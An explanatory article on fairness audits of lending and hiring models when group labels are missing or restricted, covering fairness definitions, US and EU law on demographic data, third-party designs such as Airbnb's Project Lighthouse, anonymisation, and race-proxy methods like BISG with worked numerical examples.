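# Auditing a model's use of sensitive information when the auditor may not hold that information

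## What does the auditor need to know, and why can it not hold the data?

A fairness audit checks whether an automated decision system, such as a model that scores loan or job applications, produces worse results for some groups of people than for others. Laws in many countries restrict discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes. The model provider is the organisation that owns or runs the model, and the auditor is the outside party that checks it. The auditor typically records the model's decisions on a set of cases, called the audit set, and compares the results between groups. To do this, the auditor needs a group label for each person, which records the group that person belongs to. Often nobody has recorded these labels, or the people who hold them are not allowed to share them. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have worked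 on audits that can be done despite these limits, for instance by computing on encrypted labels. A related problem has appeared in outside testing of the most capable AI models, because developers restrict access to the model and testers want to keep their questions secret.

### A lender with a thousand applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It approves 300 applicants in group A (50%) and 140 in group B (35%). A difference between groups in a measured result is called a disparity. Here the disparity is 15 percentage points, or 0.70 when expressed as a ratio (35/50).

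Whether this is unfair depends on what one means by fair, and researchers have proposed a great many definitions. Write Z for an applicant's group and Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval. Demographic parity is the demand that both groups have the same approval rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B)

The lender misses it by the 15 points. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, reviews two complaints against this definition. It takes in only the group and the decision, so a lender could satisfy it by approving the best-qualified applicants of one group and the worst-qualified of the other. It also condemns differences that may have an innocent source. The stock case is admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall because they applied to more competitive departments, while department by department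 they did slightly better. (Kilbertus adds that the explanation should leave a reader uneasy, since women may have had bad reasons for avoiding the other departments.)

Equal opportunity brings in what actually happens afterwards. Let Y = 1 stand for an applicant who would repay the loan. The definition then requires the same approval rate among those applicants only:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = B)

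Suppose 400 people in group A would repay and the lender approves 280 of them, or 70%, while 200 people in group B would repay and it approves 120 of them, or 60%. The disparity is now 10 points. If all 140 approvals in group B had gone to people who would repay, the rate there would be 140/200, also 70%, and the lender would satisfy equal opportunity despite its 15-point gap in approvals. To use this finer measure, the auditor needs repayment records as well as group labels, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

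Neither measure settles whether the lender has broken the law. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb in hiring that a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's deserves a closer look, and 0.70 is below that. The law firm Constangy warned employers in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that the federal guidelines on such comparisons may disappear while liability for disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group) remains. In consumer lending, by contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule in April 2026 that removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation. According to the notice on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The 15-point gap therefore calls for an explanation, but whether anyone is obliged to give one depends on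 the industry and the jurisdiction.

### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A lender's model may still need auditing even if it does not use the protected attribute. Leaving the attribute out, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does little to prevent disparities because other inputs carry much of the same information. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that automated systems usually discriminate through such correlations, with no demographic variable among the inputs. One of their examples is a résumé-screening tool that Amazon scrapped after it turned out to mark applicants down for experience with organisations such as "Women Who Code".

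To see how the lending example can come about, suppose the lender's model relies heavily on the applicant's district, so that 60% of applicants from the north and 20% of those from the south get a loan, regardless of their group.

| | North: approved / applicants | South: approved / applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 / 450 | 30 / 150 | 300 / 600 (50%) |
| Group B | 90 / 150 | 50 / 250 | 140 / 400 (35%) |
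| Everyone | 360 / 600 | 80 / 400 | 440 / 1,000 (44%) |

Within each district, the two groups have the same approval rate. The overall gap is still 15 points because most of group B lives in the south. Deleting the group labels would not change this gap, but no one could detect it from the lender's files, which would contain only the totals in the bottom row. Those totals are consistent with many different breakdowns by group. For example, if 60% of each group lived in the north, the same 360 and 80 approvals would give both groups a rate of 44%.

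### Why the labels are missing

Whether a lender may ask for sensitive information depends partly on the kind of loan. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A lender testing its own compliance may ask, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. For most home loans, the lender has to ask. An auditor could therefore work out the upper rows of the table from a mortgage lender's files but not from a credit-card company's, even if both used the same model.

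Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 workers have filed yearly counts of their staff by sex, race and job category. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement, saying it does not need the data to enforce the law (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations by default from processing special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act now has a narrow exception for detecting bias, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* outlines.

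*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) is the best account of how such rules work inside companies, though it is a few years old. It draws on interviews with 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or near it, 34 of them at for-profit technology companies and most of them in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a serious barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender. Few practitioners could get data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias. One product manager recalled colleagues asking "Where's race?" after every assessment.

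Privacy law was only one obstacle to collecting sensitive data. Several interviewees feared liability, since a company that measures a disparity and has no plan to remove it has produced evidence for a future plaintiff. Others expected bad publicity just from asking for the information. Lawyers tended to decide against collecting anything unless a rule required it. Outside auditors and consultants had less access than staff. Some received pseudonymised data, but many had to advise clients without ever seeing their data, and relied on public datasets from a similar field instead. At some banks, even the engineers never saw the labels. A separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it failed, partly to prevent anyone from designing a model just to pass the test.

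The sample is small and skewed towards American technology firms, and the law has changed a lot since, but the complaint persists. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) surveyed the technical literature and found that most methods still assume a full set of group labels. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) at LinkedIn describe the legal limits and cultural sensitivity of demographic data as the problem their measurement system has to solve.

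People can also decline to answer. A practitioner interviewed by Andrus and colleagues had asked users of a social media platform whether they would share more about themselves, and the users wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing data for an audit in which no single party would see their answers in readable form. Respondents trusted research centres more than commercial companies. When they ranked the audit's features directly, they put privacy protection and the kind of data near the top. When they chose between concrete scenarios, the audit's purpose and the payment mattered more, and requests for more data made them more willing to share. The researchers had not expected this and tentatively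 attributed it to a sense of contributing more. On this evidence, people do distrust such requests, but how much depends a good deal on who asks and why. The choices were hypothetical, though, and a job seeker facing an actual employer has less freedom to refuse, which is one reason consent is a shaky legal basis in hiring.

Andrus and Villeneuve give reasons to be wary of creating a file of group labels. Someone could use it for the discrimination it was meant to expose. A company could use it for purposes that the people in it never agreed to, and officials could use it to find people to detain or deport. Giving the file to a well-meaning auditor does not remove these risks. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying difficulty the copy problem, meaning that no technical barrier limits what people can do with information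 once they receive it. Appointing an overseer gives one more party a copy, and that party then needs oversight too.

### What an audit has to protect

The lender also has a secret to protect, which is its model. The model may have cost a great deal to build, and if the auditor held a full copy, that copy could reach a competitor or help applicants game their scores. In the fairness check that Kilbertus and colleagues designed, a regulator tests the model while each applicant's group label stays known only to that applicant and the model stays known only to the lender. The regulator does see the remaining, less sensitive data about each applicant.

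The auditor may also need to keep the audit set secret from the provider. A provider that knows which cases will count can do well on those without changing how it handles the rest. This is often a minor worry in lending, because the audit can cover all past decisions, but it is a major one when the auditor writes the test, as in evaluations of frontier AI models.

An audit need not keep the group labels, the model and the audit set all secret, and a design that hides one of them may expose another. The kind of protection also matters. Trask and colleagues use a letter to distinguish input privacy from output privacy. The envelope provides input privacy because it keeps the postal service from reading the letter. In an audit, input privacy means that the parties can compute the disparity without seeing each other's data. Leaving a delicate matter out of the letter provides output privacy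 because it protects the writer from the recipient. An audit can have one without the other. Suppose the lender's audit runs on encrypted labels and publishes only that the lender approved 140 of 400 people in group B. A day later one more person applies, the audit runs again, and the published figure is 141 of 401. Anyone who knows who applied that day can now infer that the applicant is in group B and got the loan, though no one has decrypted anything.

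The wax seal shows the recipient that nobody has tampered with the letter. An audit needs similar assurance that the reported 0.70 is the correct result of the agreed calculation. Trask and colleagues distinguish between verifying the processing and verifying that the data came from the intended source, since a correct calculation on invented inputs is worthless. They also observe that verification conflicts with privacy, because the easiest way to convince somebody of a result is to show them everything that went into it.

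Even all of this together does not stop a lender from guessing a group label. In the table above, 250 of the 400 southern applicants belong to group B. A lender that knows this proportion can guess that a southern applicant belongs to group B and be right 62.5% of the time, with no help from the audit. Kilbertus concedes that the encrypted protocols prevent the label from being sent in readable form but do not stop a determined lender from inferring it.

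### Curious parties and cheating parties

How much protection a design gives depends on how the parties behave. A curious party, which cryptographers call semi-honest, follows every agreed step but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A cheating party, which they call malicious, departs from the agreed steps whenever that serves its purpose.

A protocol meets an exact standard of secrecy against a curious party if a program, given only that party's own input and final result, could produce a convincing imitation of everything the party saw while the protocol ran. The party then learns nothing from the messages beyond the result it was entitled to. Kilbertus states a privacy guarantee of this kind for training a fair model on encrypted labels, provided the lender and regulator do not collude. This condition is essential because each holds one part of every label, and the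 two parts together reveal it.

A cheating lender can also alter its answers if it can tell which cases belong to the audit and roughly who is in group B. If the 1,000 applicants are the audit set, switching 60 rejections in group B to approvals brings that group to 200 approvals out of 400 and closes the gap. Switching only 20 is enough to raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. Smaller groups require fewer changes. If group B had 40 people and 14 approvals, changing six answers would make the rates equal.

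*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses calculations on several real datasets, including the criminal-risk scores in COMPAS, to compare an ordinary audit with an "oblivious" one, in which the auditor picks the audit set from a larger pool of candidate cases without the provider learning which ones. With the same number of cases in the final audit set, the oblivious audit was more likely to expose the manipulation, often about twice as likely. Cheating was much harder to detect when the groups were imbalanced. Hiding the audit set does not help, however, against a lender that answers every question truthfully with one model and then decides real applications with another.

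## Can a trusted third party hold the sensitive data instead?

If a lender is not allowed to keep group labels, another organisation could keep them on its behalf. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed this in 2017, in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World*. Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* summarises their proposal as having trusted third parties selectively store the data that companies need to discover discrimination and build fairness constraints into their models. The third party could assess a finished model, help train or correct one, or prepare the data before the company sees it.

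Assessing a finished model is the simplest of these jobs. For the lender with 1,000 applicants, it could go as follows:

1. The lender gives each applicant a random reference number along with the decision.
2. The third party asks each applicant for a group label and the reference number. The lender takes no part in this.
3. The lender sends the third party a list of reference numbers and decisions, with no names or other details.
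4. The third party matches the two lists by number and returns only the number of applicants and approvals in each group.
5. The third party deletes both lists.

The lender now knows about its 15-point disparity without having seen any labels. To measure equal opportunity, it has to add repayment records to the list in step 3. To find out why the gap exists, it has to add the applicants' districts as well. Each extra column makes it easier for the third party to identify the person behind a reference number, so explaining a disparity exposes people more than finding it does.

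Correcting the model takes more exchanges with the third party. Suppose the lender tries ten versions of its model, each with a different weight on the district, and the third party reports the disparity for each. The lender can then choose a version that narrows the gap while losing little accuracy. But the lender now has ten results about the same 1,000 people, and comparing them can reveal a person's group, just as comparing totals published a day apart can. The corrected model also has to work without group labels, because the lender will not know new applicants' groups either.

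A third party might prepare the data by replacing each applicant's district with a score that does not help to predict the group. The lender can then train any model on the altered file without further contact with the third party. However, the third party has to hold the full application files, the lender loses any information about repayment that the district provided, and the remaining columns may still predict the group when combined.

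### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb has used a third party in this way in the United States since 2020. Guests had reported that hosts turned them away because of their race, and the company wanted to measure the problem. Hosts, not a model, accept or reject booking requests, but the difficulty with labels is the same. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which measures perceived race because hosts react to the impression that a guest's name and photo make.

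Airbnb starts with a table of how many requests hosts accepted and rejected for each guest. A program replaces each user ID with a random row number, makes the counts less precise and discards the link between ID and row number. It also writes a file with each guest's row number, first name and profile photo, encrypted so that only an outside research partner can open it. People at the partner assign each guest a perceived race based on the name and photo. They send back only the row numbers and races, encrypted for a small team at Airbnb. Airbnb's software then joins the races to the counts, removes the row numbers and deletes the exchanged files. Airbnb deletes the finished table after 30 days.

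The partner therefore never learns how a guest's bookings turned out, and Airbnb is not supposed to learn any named guest's race. Unlike in the lender's audit above, the partner supplies the labels and Airbnb does the counting.

Removing names does not stop someone from linking a guest to a race. If only one guest has 11 acceptances and one rejection, anyone with access to Airbnb's ordinary records can find that guest's row and read the race. Two rules guard against this. The first, k-anonymity, requires each row to match at least k − 1 other rows in every column except the sensitive one. Someone who knows a guest's counts can then narrow the guest down to no fewer than k rows. If all the matching rows list the same race, however, the guest's race is still revealed. The second rule, p-sensitivity, therefore requires each set of matching rows to contain at least p different values in the sensitive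 column.

Basu and colleagues illustrate the rules with five guests, using k = 2 and p = 2:

| Guest | Accepted / rejected | Made 2-anonymous | Partner's label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1.5 | white | white |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1.5 | white | black |
| 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | white | white |
| 4 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | black | black |
| 5 | 11 / 1 | removed | none | none |

Guests 1 and 2 get the average of their rejections, and guest 5, who resembles no other guest, is removed. Because the partner perceived guests 1 and 2 as white, the software changes one of their two labels at random. These changes distort the results severely because the table is so small. Removing guest 5 cuts the overall acceptance rate from 17 out of 23 requests (74%) to 6 out of 11 (55%). Among the remaining guests, the acceptance rate is 50% for white guests and 67% for the black guest under the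 partner's labels, but 54.5% for both groups under the final labels.

The damage is much smaller with realistic numbers. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, in which Airbnb tests whether a change to its site narrows the gap in acceptance rates. They ran each set-up about 1,000 times to find the smallest change in the gap that a test would detect at least 80% of the time. With k at 5 or 10, anonymisation raised that minimum by 0 to 0.25 percentage points, or up to 20% in relative terms. It also made improvements look smaller than they were. With 400,000 requests and a true narrowing of one percentage point, the average estimate was 0.97 points at k = 5 and 0.89 at k = 100. The team chose k = 5 and p = 2 and proposed running experiments for longer to make up for the lost precision.

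These rules only stop an attacker from being certain of a guest's label. A set of five rows with four white labels and one black label satisfies both rules, and anyone who knows a guest is in that set can guess "white" with 80% confidence. The team accepted this because it aimed to prevent people from targeting guests by race on a large scale, and somebody interested in a handful of guests could just look at their photos.

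The team also listed ways to defeat the system. An Airbnb insider could alter the program to keep the link between user IDs and row numbers, which would reveal the perceived race of everyone in the dataset. The team rated this attack as unlikely but high-impact. It rated another attack as likely: an employee of the research partner could match the profile photos against public ones and link names to perceived races. To make this harder, Airbnb began work on disguising the faces, though this also makes perceived race harder to judge.

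Airbnb then had to check whether an anonymised table was still good enough to use. It never had an original that included race to compare the table with, so it checks the other columns instead. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes these checks. For example, the anonymised numbers must have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the originals, and at least 99% of the rows must remain. To test these thresholds, the team anonymised synthetic versions of a public census dataset about 400,000 times and checked whether statistical tests for racial differences still led to the same conclusion. The conclusions matched in 95.7% of cases where the data met the thresholds and in 74.3% of cases where it did not. Most of the errors were real differences that the anonymised data no longer showed.

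This protection requires data from more people. Bloomston and colleagues report that an analysis that needs n records without anonymisation usually needs up to 2n with it. One real analysis needed 200,000 records.

Airbnb's published results concern the booking success rate, the share of attempted bookings that end in a confirmed reservation, including Instant Book reservations, which need no host approval. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), guests perceived as Black succeeded 91.4% of the time in 2021 and guests perceived as white 94.1%. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had shrunk from 2.7 points to 1.4. Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reported that the 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests.

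The improvement looks more modest when failure rates are compared between groups. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' booking attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of white guests', a rate 46% higher. In 2023 the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%, a rate 37% higher. Airbnb credits several changes, such as opening Instant Book to more guests and making pending requests more prominent to hosts, but it does not say how much each contributed. Lighthouse also found a possible cause of the gap. Guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests with reviews are more likely to get a booking. Airbnb has since made it easier for guests to get reviews when they travel on someone else's reservation.

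### Consent and the AI Act's exception

Airbnb runs Lighthouse only in the United States. In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing sensitive data by default but lists exceptions. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how these rules apply to hiring systems already in use, and concludes that explicit consent is the only exception likely to help. Consent has to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, doubts that this is possible when one side has power over the other, as an employer has over an applicant.

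They propose that a third party, which must be independent of the employer, ask candidates for their sensitive data. The employer must stay out of the collection. Candidates should hear the outcome of their application before anyone asks for their data, so that they have nothing to lose by refusing. Participation must be voluntary, and the third party may use the data only to monitor fairness. He and colleagues built a protocol along these lines with the job platform InfoJobs, adding multiparty computation so that no single organisation sees the labels in readable form.

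The AI Act allows some processing of sensitive data without consent. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit systems, process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. As He and colleagues read it, this covered the data used to develop a system but not the monitoring of its decisions afterwards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception into a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that uses a bought-in hiring tool can therefore invoke it. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Most duties for high-risk hiring and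 credit systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators explained in a recital that they wanted the exception available earlier so that providers could prepare.

The exception still has strict conditions, and two of them greatly affect third-party audits. First, the sensitive data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", according to the text of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that collects labels under this exception can run its own bias test but, on a plain reading, cannot give the labels to an outside auditor. The article does not say whether a contractor working on the company's instructions counts as another party. Second, the exception applies only if other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. If a system like Lighthouse works well enough,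 a company may find it hard to argue that it needs identifiable labels.

The exception therefore does little to help the third-party design, which still depends on consent. The new provision for deployers and other systems also does not require anyone to look for bias.

### Are coded or split labels still personal data?

The ban on transmitting sensitive data would matter less if replacing the name on a label with a code meant the label was no longer personal data. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the Board could trace back to people. The Court held that such pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient.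 They are if the recipient has means of identifying the people that it is reasonably likely to use. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could still trace the codes. The Board's duty to inform the commenters of who would receive their comments also arose at collection, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify them.

The lender can trace every reference number to a name, so a list of numbers and labels would be personal data if the lender held it. The third party might argue that the same list is not personal data when the third party holds it, provided that it collected no names or email addresses and cannot get them from the lender.

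Secret sharing splits a label into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. An organisation with a single part has a stronger argument, because that part alone contains no information about the person. But the argument fails if the organisation can realistically obtain the other part. Anyone who handled the label before the split also needed a legal basis. This is an inference from the ruling's reasoning, as the ruling was not about secret sharing. The rules may change, since a separate EU proposal on data and privacy law was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper.

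### What American law changes

Outside home loans, an American lender may ask applicants about race only to test its own compliance, and a third party it hires to ask would probably need the same exception. Airbnb's partner judges race from names and photos, so it doesn't have to ask, but a lender often has no photo of the applicant.

The larger change is that some lenders now have less incentive to measure disparities. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and a year later the CFPB dropped its effects test. Disparate-impact claims are still possible in some areas. Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. Mortgage lenders, which already have the labels, therefore still face possible claims. Credit-card companies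 lack the labels and now have little legal reason to pay a third party to look for disparities.

### Breaches, oversight and missing answers

A third party that serves many lenders would build up labels for a large part of the population, which would make it a more attractive target than any one lender. It can reduce the danger by storing labels under reference numbers and deleting them after each audit, but then it has to ask everyone again for the next one. Splitting the data between two organisations, as Lighthouse does with bookings and races, forces a thief to break into both, but it does not help if the two organisations, or dishonest employees at each, cooperate.

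Somebody also has to pay the third party and check its work. Airbnb's research partner works under a confidentiality agreement with Airbnb, and Airbnb's own security staff review its systems. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they leave the company under study in charge of the outside party. Airbnb also chooses what to measure, does the calculation and decides what to publish. It consulted civil rights and privacy groups about the design and published the method in detail, which is more than most companies do. But nobody outside Airbnb can recompute the 91.4% from the original table, because the system deletes that table after 30 days. A regulator could fund and supervise the third party instead, although many people would be uneasy about a state body holding a record of their ethnicity or religion.

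The provider has to trust labels it cannot see. Suppose the third party mislabels one in ten applicants in each group of the lending example. The measured approval rates become 49% and 37%, so the measured disparity falls from 15 points to 12, and the lender could not detect the error. The third party can check its labels by having several people judge the same cases independently and reporting how often they agree, as Basu and colleagues plan to do. Agreement shows that the labels are consistent, which is most of what matters for perceived race, but not that they match how people describe themselves.

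The third party has the same problem in reverse, because the lender could send it false decisions. Applicants know whether they got the loan, so the third party can ask them about the decision when it asks for the label, and compare their answers with the lender's list.

Missing answers are harder to deal with. He et al. warn that applicants' reluctance to share sensitive data may leave an audit with sparse and biased samples. Suppose half of the lender's approved applicants reply, along with half of the rejected applicants in group A but only a quarter of those in group B. The third party would count 150 approvals among 300 replies from group A (50%) and 70 among 135 from group B (52%), and the 15-point disparity would vanish. It could tell that the replies were skewed, because 51% of the people who replied got a loan while the lender approved only 44% of all applicants. But it could not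 tell which group's rejected applicants had not replied, and reweighting the replies to match the 44% would not restore the gap. Asking only after the decision, as the consent rules seem to require, may make this worse, since rejected applicants have little reason to help the lender.

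## Where do the group labels come from when nobody recorded them?

Encryption can keep group labels secret, but a credit-card company and its auditor still need another approach if nobody has recorded the labels. They can ask applicants, estimate each applicant's group from other information, or combine the company's files with public statistics to work out which disparities remain possible. Occasionally, a public record includes the label. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) explains that auditors of online advertising have taken race from voter lists, but only a few American states publish lists that include it.

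### Asking people

The survey of European job seekers by He and colleagues gives some idea of who would answer and on what terms. Participants read an illustrated introduction to an audit that uses secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret. After passing a short comprehension test, each participant made five choices between two versions of the audit, with "none of these" as a third option. The versions differed in seven features, including the payment, the audit's purpose and the organisation that would store the data. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and sought 300 more non-white participants because the first batches were mostly white. They analysed 795 of the 833 responses.

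Payment, which participants put last in their direct ranking, accounted for 23.6% of the influence on their choices, the place of storage for 20.3%, the purpose for 19.2% and the privacy mechanism for 15.1%. Participants also rated single options, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100:

| Feature | Less acceptable option | More acceptable option |
|---|---|---|
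| Payment | none: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 |
| Protection | anonymisation and encryption: 76 | the same, with the data split between organisations: 86 |
| Storage | commercial company: 57 | research centre: 77 |
| Who runs the audit | developer of the hiring system: 64 | auditing agency or regulator: 74 |
| Data requested | demographic data only: 67 | also hiring decisions and qualifications: 75 |

Splitting the data, the part of MPC that participants saw, helps, but a small gift card helps more. However, people who already answer surveys for money may care more about payment than other job seekers do.

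Who replies matters more than how many do. Suppose that half of the lender's applicants in group A reply and a quarter of those in group B, regardless of whether they got the loan. The third party then has 300 replies from group A and 100 from group B. On average it will still find approval rates of 50% and 35%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on the gap. The estimated gap becomes biased when the decision to reply depends on the outcome, and does so differently in the two groups. If group B's rejected applicants tend not to reply, the survey can miss the whole disparity, as in the earlier example. If people who suspect discrimination are more likely to reply, the survey will exaggerate the disparity instead.

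Among the job seekers, non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept basic anonymisation and encryption (80 versus 74), and people who had faced discrimination in job applications gave the privacy mechanism less weight in their choices. Participants under 45 liked the $5 card more than older ones did, while older participants were more open to sharing without pay. Payment may therefore attract different people as well as more people.

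### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard American method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses two kinds of census data, the racial make-up of the people who share a surname and the places where each group lives. For two groups, the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group B is

P(B | s, g) = P(B | s) × P(g | B) / [P(A | s) × P(g | A) + P(B | s) × P(g | B)]

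This example treats the lender's 1,000 applicants as the whole population. Of the 400 people in group B, 250 (62.5%) live in the south, compared with 150 of the 600 in group A (25%). Suppose a southern applicant has a surname for which 30% of holders are in group B and 70% are in group A. Multiplying each surname percentage by the share of that group living in the south gives 0.30 × 0.625 = 0.1875 for group B and 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175 for group A. The probability that the applicant is in group B is therefore 0.1875/0.3625, or 52%. For a northern applicant with the same surname, it is 18%.

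Multiplying the two pieces of information is correct only if, within each group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. The two are often related, partly because relatives who share a surname may live near one another, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Broad census categories also create this problem. For example, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that "Asian" covers people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese descent, whose surnames and places of residence differ. They still report that the probabilities are generally well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people to whom BISG gives a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it.

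The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method in the analysis behind its $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses about race could support such a penalty. Xin and colleagues point out that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering tests based on inferred race. The method is rarely an option outside the United States because, as *ℓBISG* (2026) notes, few places have the necessary tables of surnames by race.

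### Giving everyone the likeliest label

An auditor still has to turn the probabilities into an estimate of the disparity. Giving everyone their most likely label and counting as usual can distort that estimate. Suppose the auditor in the lending example knows only the applicants' districts. The north is 75% group A and the south is 62.5% group B, so the auditor labels every northern applicant A and every southern applicant B. The estimated approval rates for A and B are then the rates for the two districts, 60% and 20%. The auditor reports a gap of 40 points when the real one is 15.

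The errors do not cancel out, because they depend on where people live, which is related to their chances of getting a loan. The 150 northerners in group B, who have good chances, count towards group A, while the 150 southerners in group A, who have poor chances, count towards group B. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme example, in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. If the rich neighbourhood is 70% one group and 30% the other, and the poor one is the reverse, the true gap in approval rates is 40 points and the estimated gap is 100.

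Auditors sometimes label only the people whose estimated probability of belonging to a group exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and drop the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicants' race. When race was inferred from location alone, the method overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and stricter thresholds increased the error. At a threshold of 90%, 63% of applicants had no label, and those still labeled as members of disadvantaged groups came from the most segregated areas, where approval rates were lower. Lower thresholds gave smaller errors, but only because two opposite biases happened to offset each other.

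Wrong labels can also make a disparity look too small. Suppose group B pays $100 more than group A for insurance on average. If 30% of the people labelled B really belong to A, and 10% of those labelled A really belong to B, the measured difference is (0.7 − 0.1) × $100 = $60, even if the errors are unrelated to the premiums. Xin and colleagues prove more generally that in regression, the usual tool in such audits, wrong labels turn each group's estimated effect into a weighted mixture of several groups' true effects. In their data on car insurance in North Carolina, the errors also varied with an area's wealth and racial make-up, so some disparities came out too small and others too large. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another model for inferring race, cites a finding that proxy errors in small-business lending biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

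Imana and colleagues found that labelling errors can also hide real differences in audits of advertising. Auditors run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare who sees them. The platform reports only totals, so the auditors have to sort people by inferred race beforehand. Errors in this sorting make the two ads' audiences look more alike than they are. The researchers correct for this by estimating how the errors affect the totals, but they first need the error rates, which they can measure only on people whose race is known.

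### Using the probabilities directly

Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate that doesn't use labels. Each southern applicant counts as 0.625 of a person in group B and 0.375 in group A. Each northern applicant counts as 0.25 in group B and 0.75 in group A. Group B therefore has 0.25 × 360 + 0.625 × 80 = 140 approvals among 0.25 × 600 + 0.625 × 400 = 400 people. Its estimated approval rate is 35% and group A's is 50%, which gives the correct gap of 15 points.

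The estimate is correct here because both groups have the same approval rate within each district. Suppose instead that the lender also favours group A within districts:

| | North: approved / applicants | South: approved / applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 290 / 450 | 40 / 150 | 330 / 600 (55%) |
| Group B | 70 / 150 | 40 / 250 | 110 / 400 (27.5%) |
| Everyone | 360 / 600 | 80 / 400 | 440 / 1,000 (44%) |

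The real gap is now 27.5 points. The bottom row has not changed, however, and the auditor sees nothing else, so the weighted estimate is still 15 points. Chen and colleagues show that with enough data this is the estimate's only error. For group B's approval rate it equals

−E[Cov(in group B, approved | proxies)] / P(B)

The covariance measures whether, among people with the same proxies, those in group B are approved more or less often than the others. In the table it averages −0.03, and dividing by group B's share of 0.4 gives an error of +7.5 points, the difference between 35% and 27.5%. Weighting therefore misses unequal treatment of neighbours, which is often what an investigator most wants to find. If the lender favoured group B within districts, the estimate would overstate the gap instead.

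When a model makes every decision, the auditor can in principle eliminate the error by including everything the model uses among the proxies, because people with identical proxies then get identical decisions. But the auditor would need each applicant's probability of belonging to group B given the full application, which census tables do not provide.

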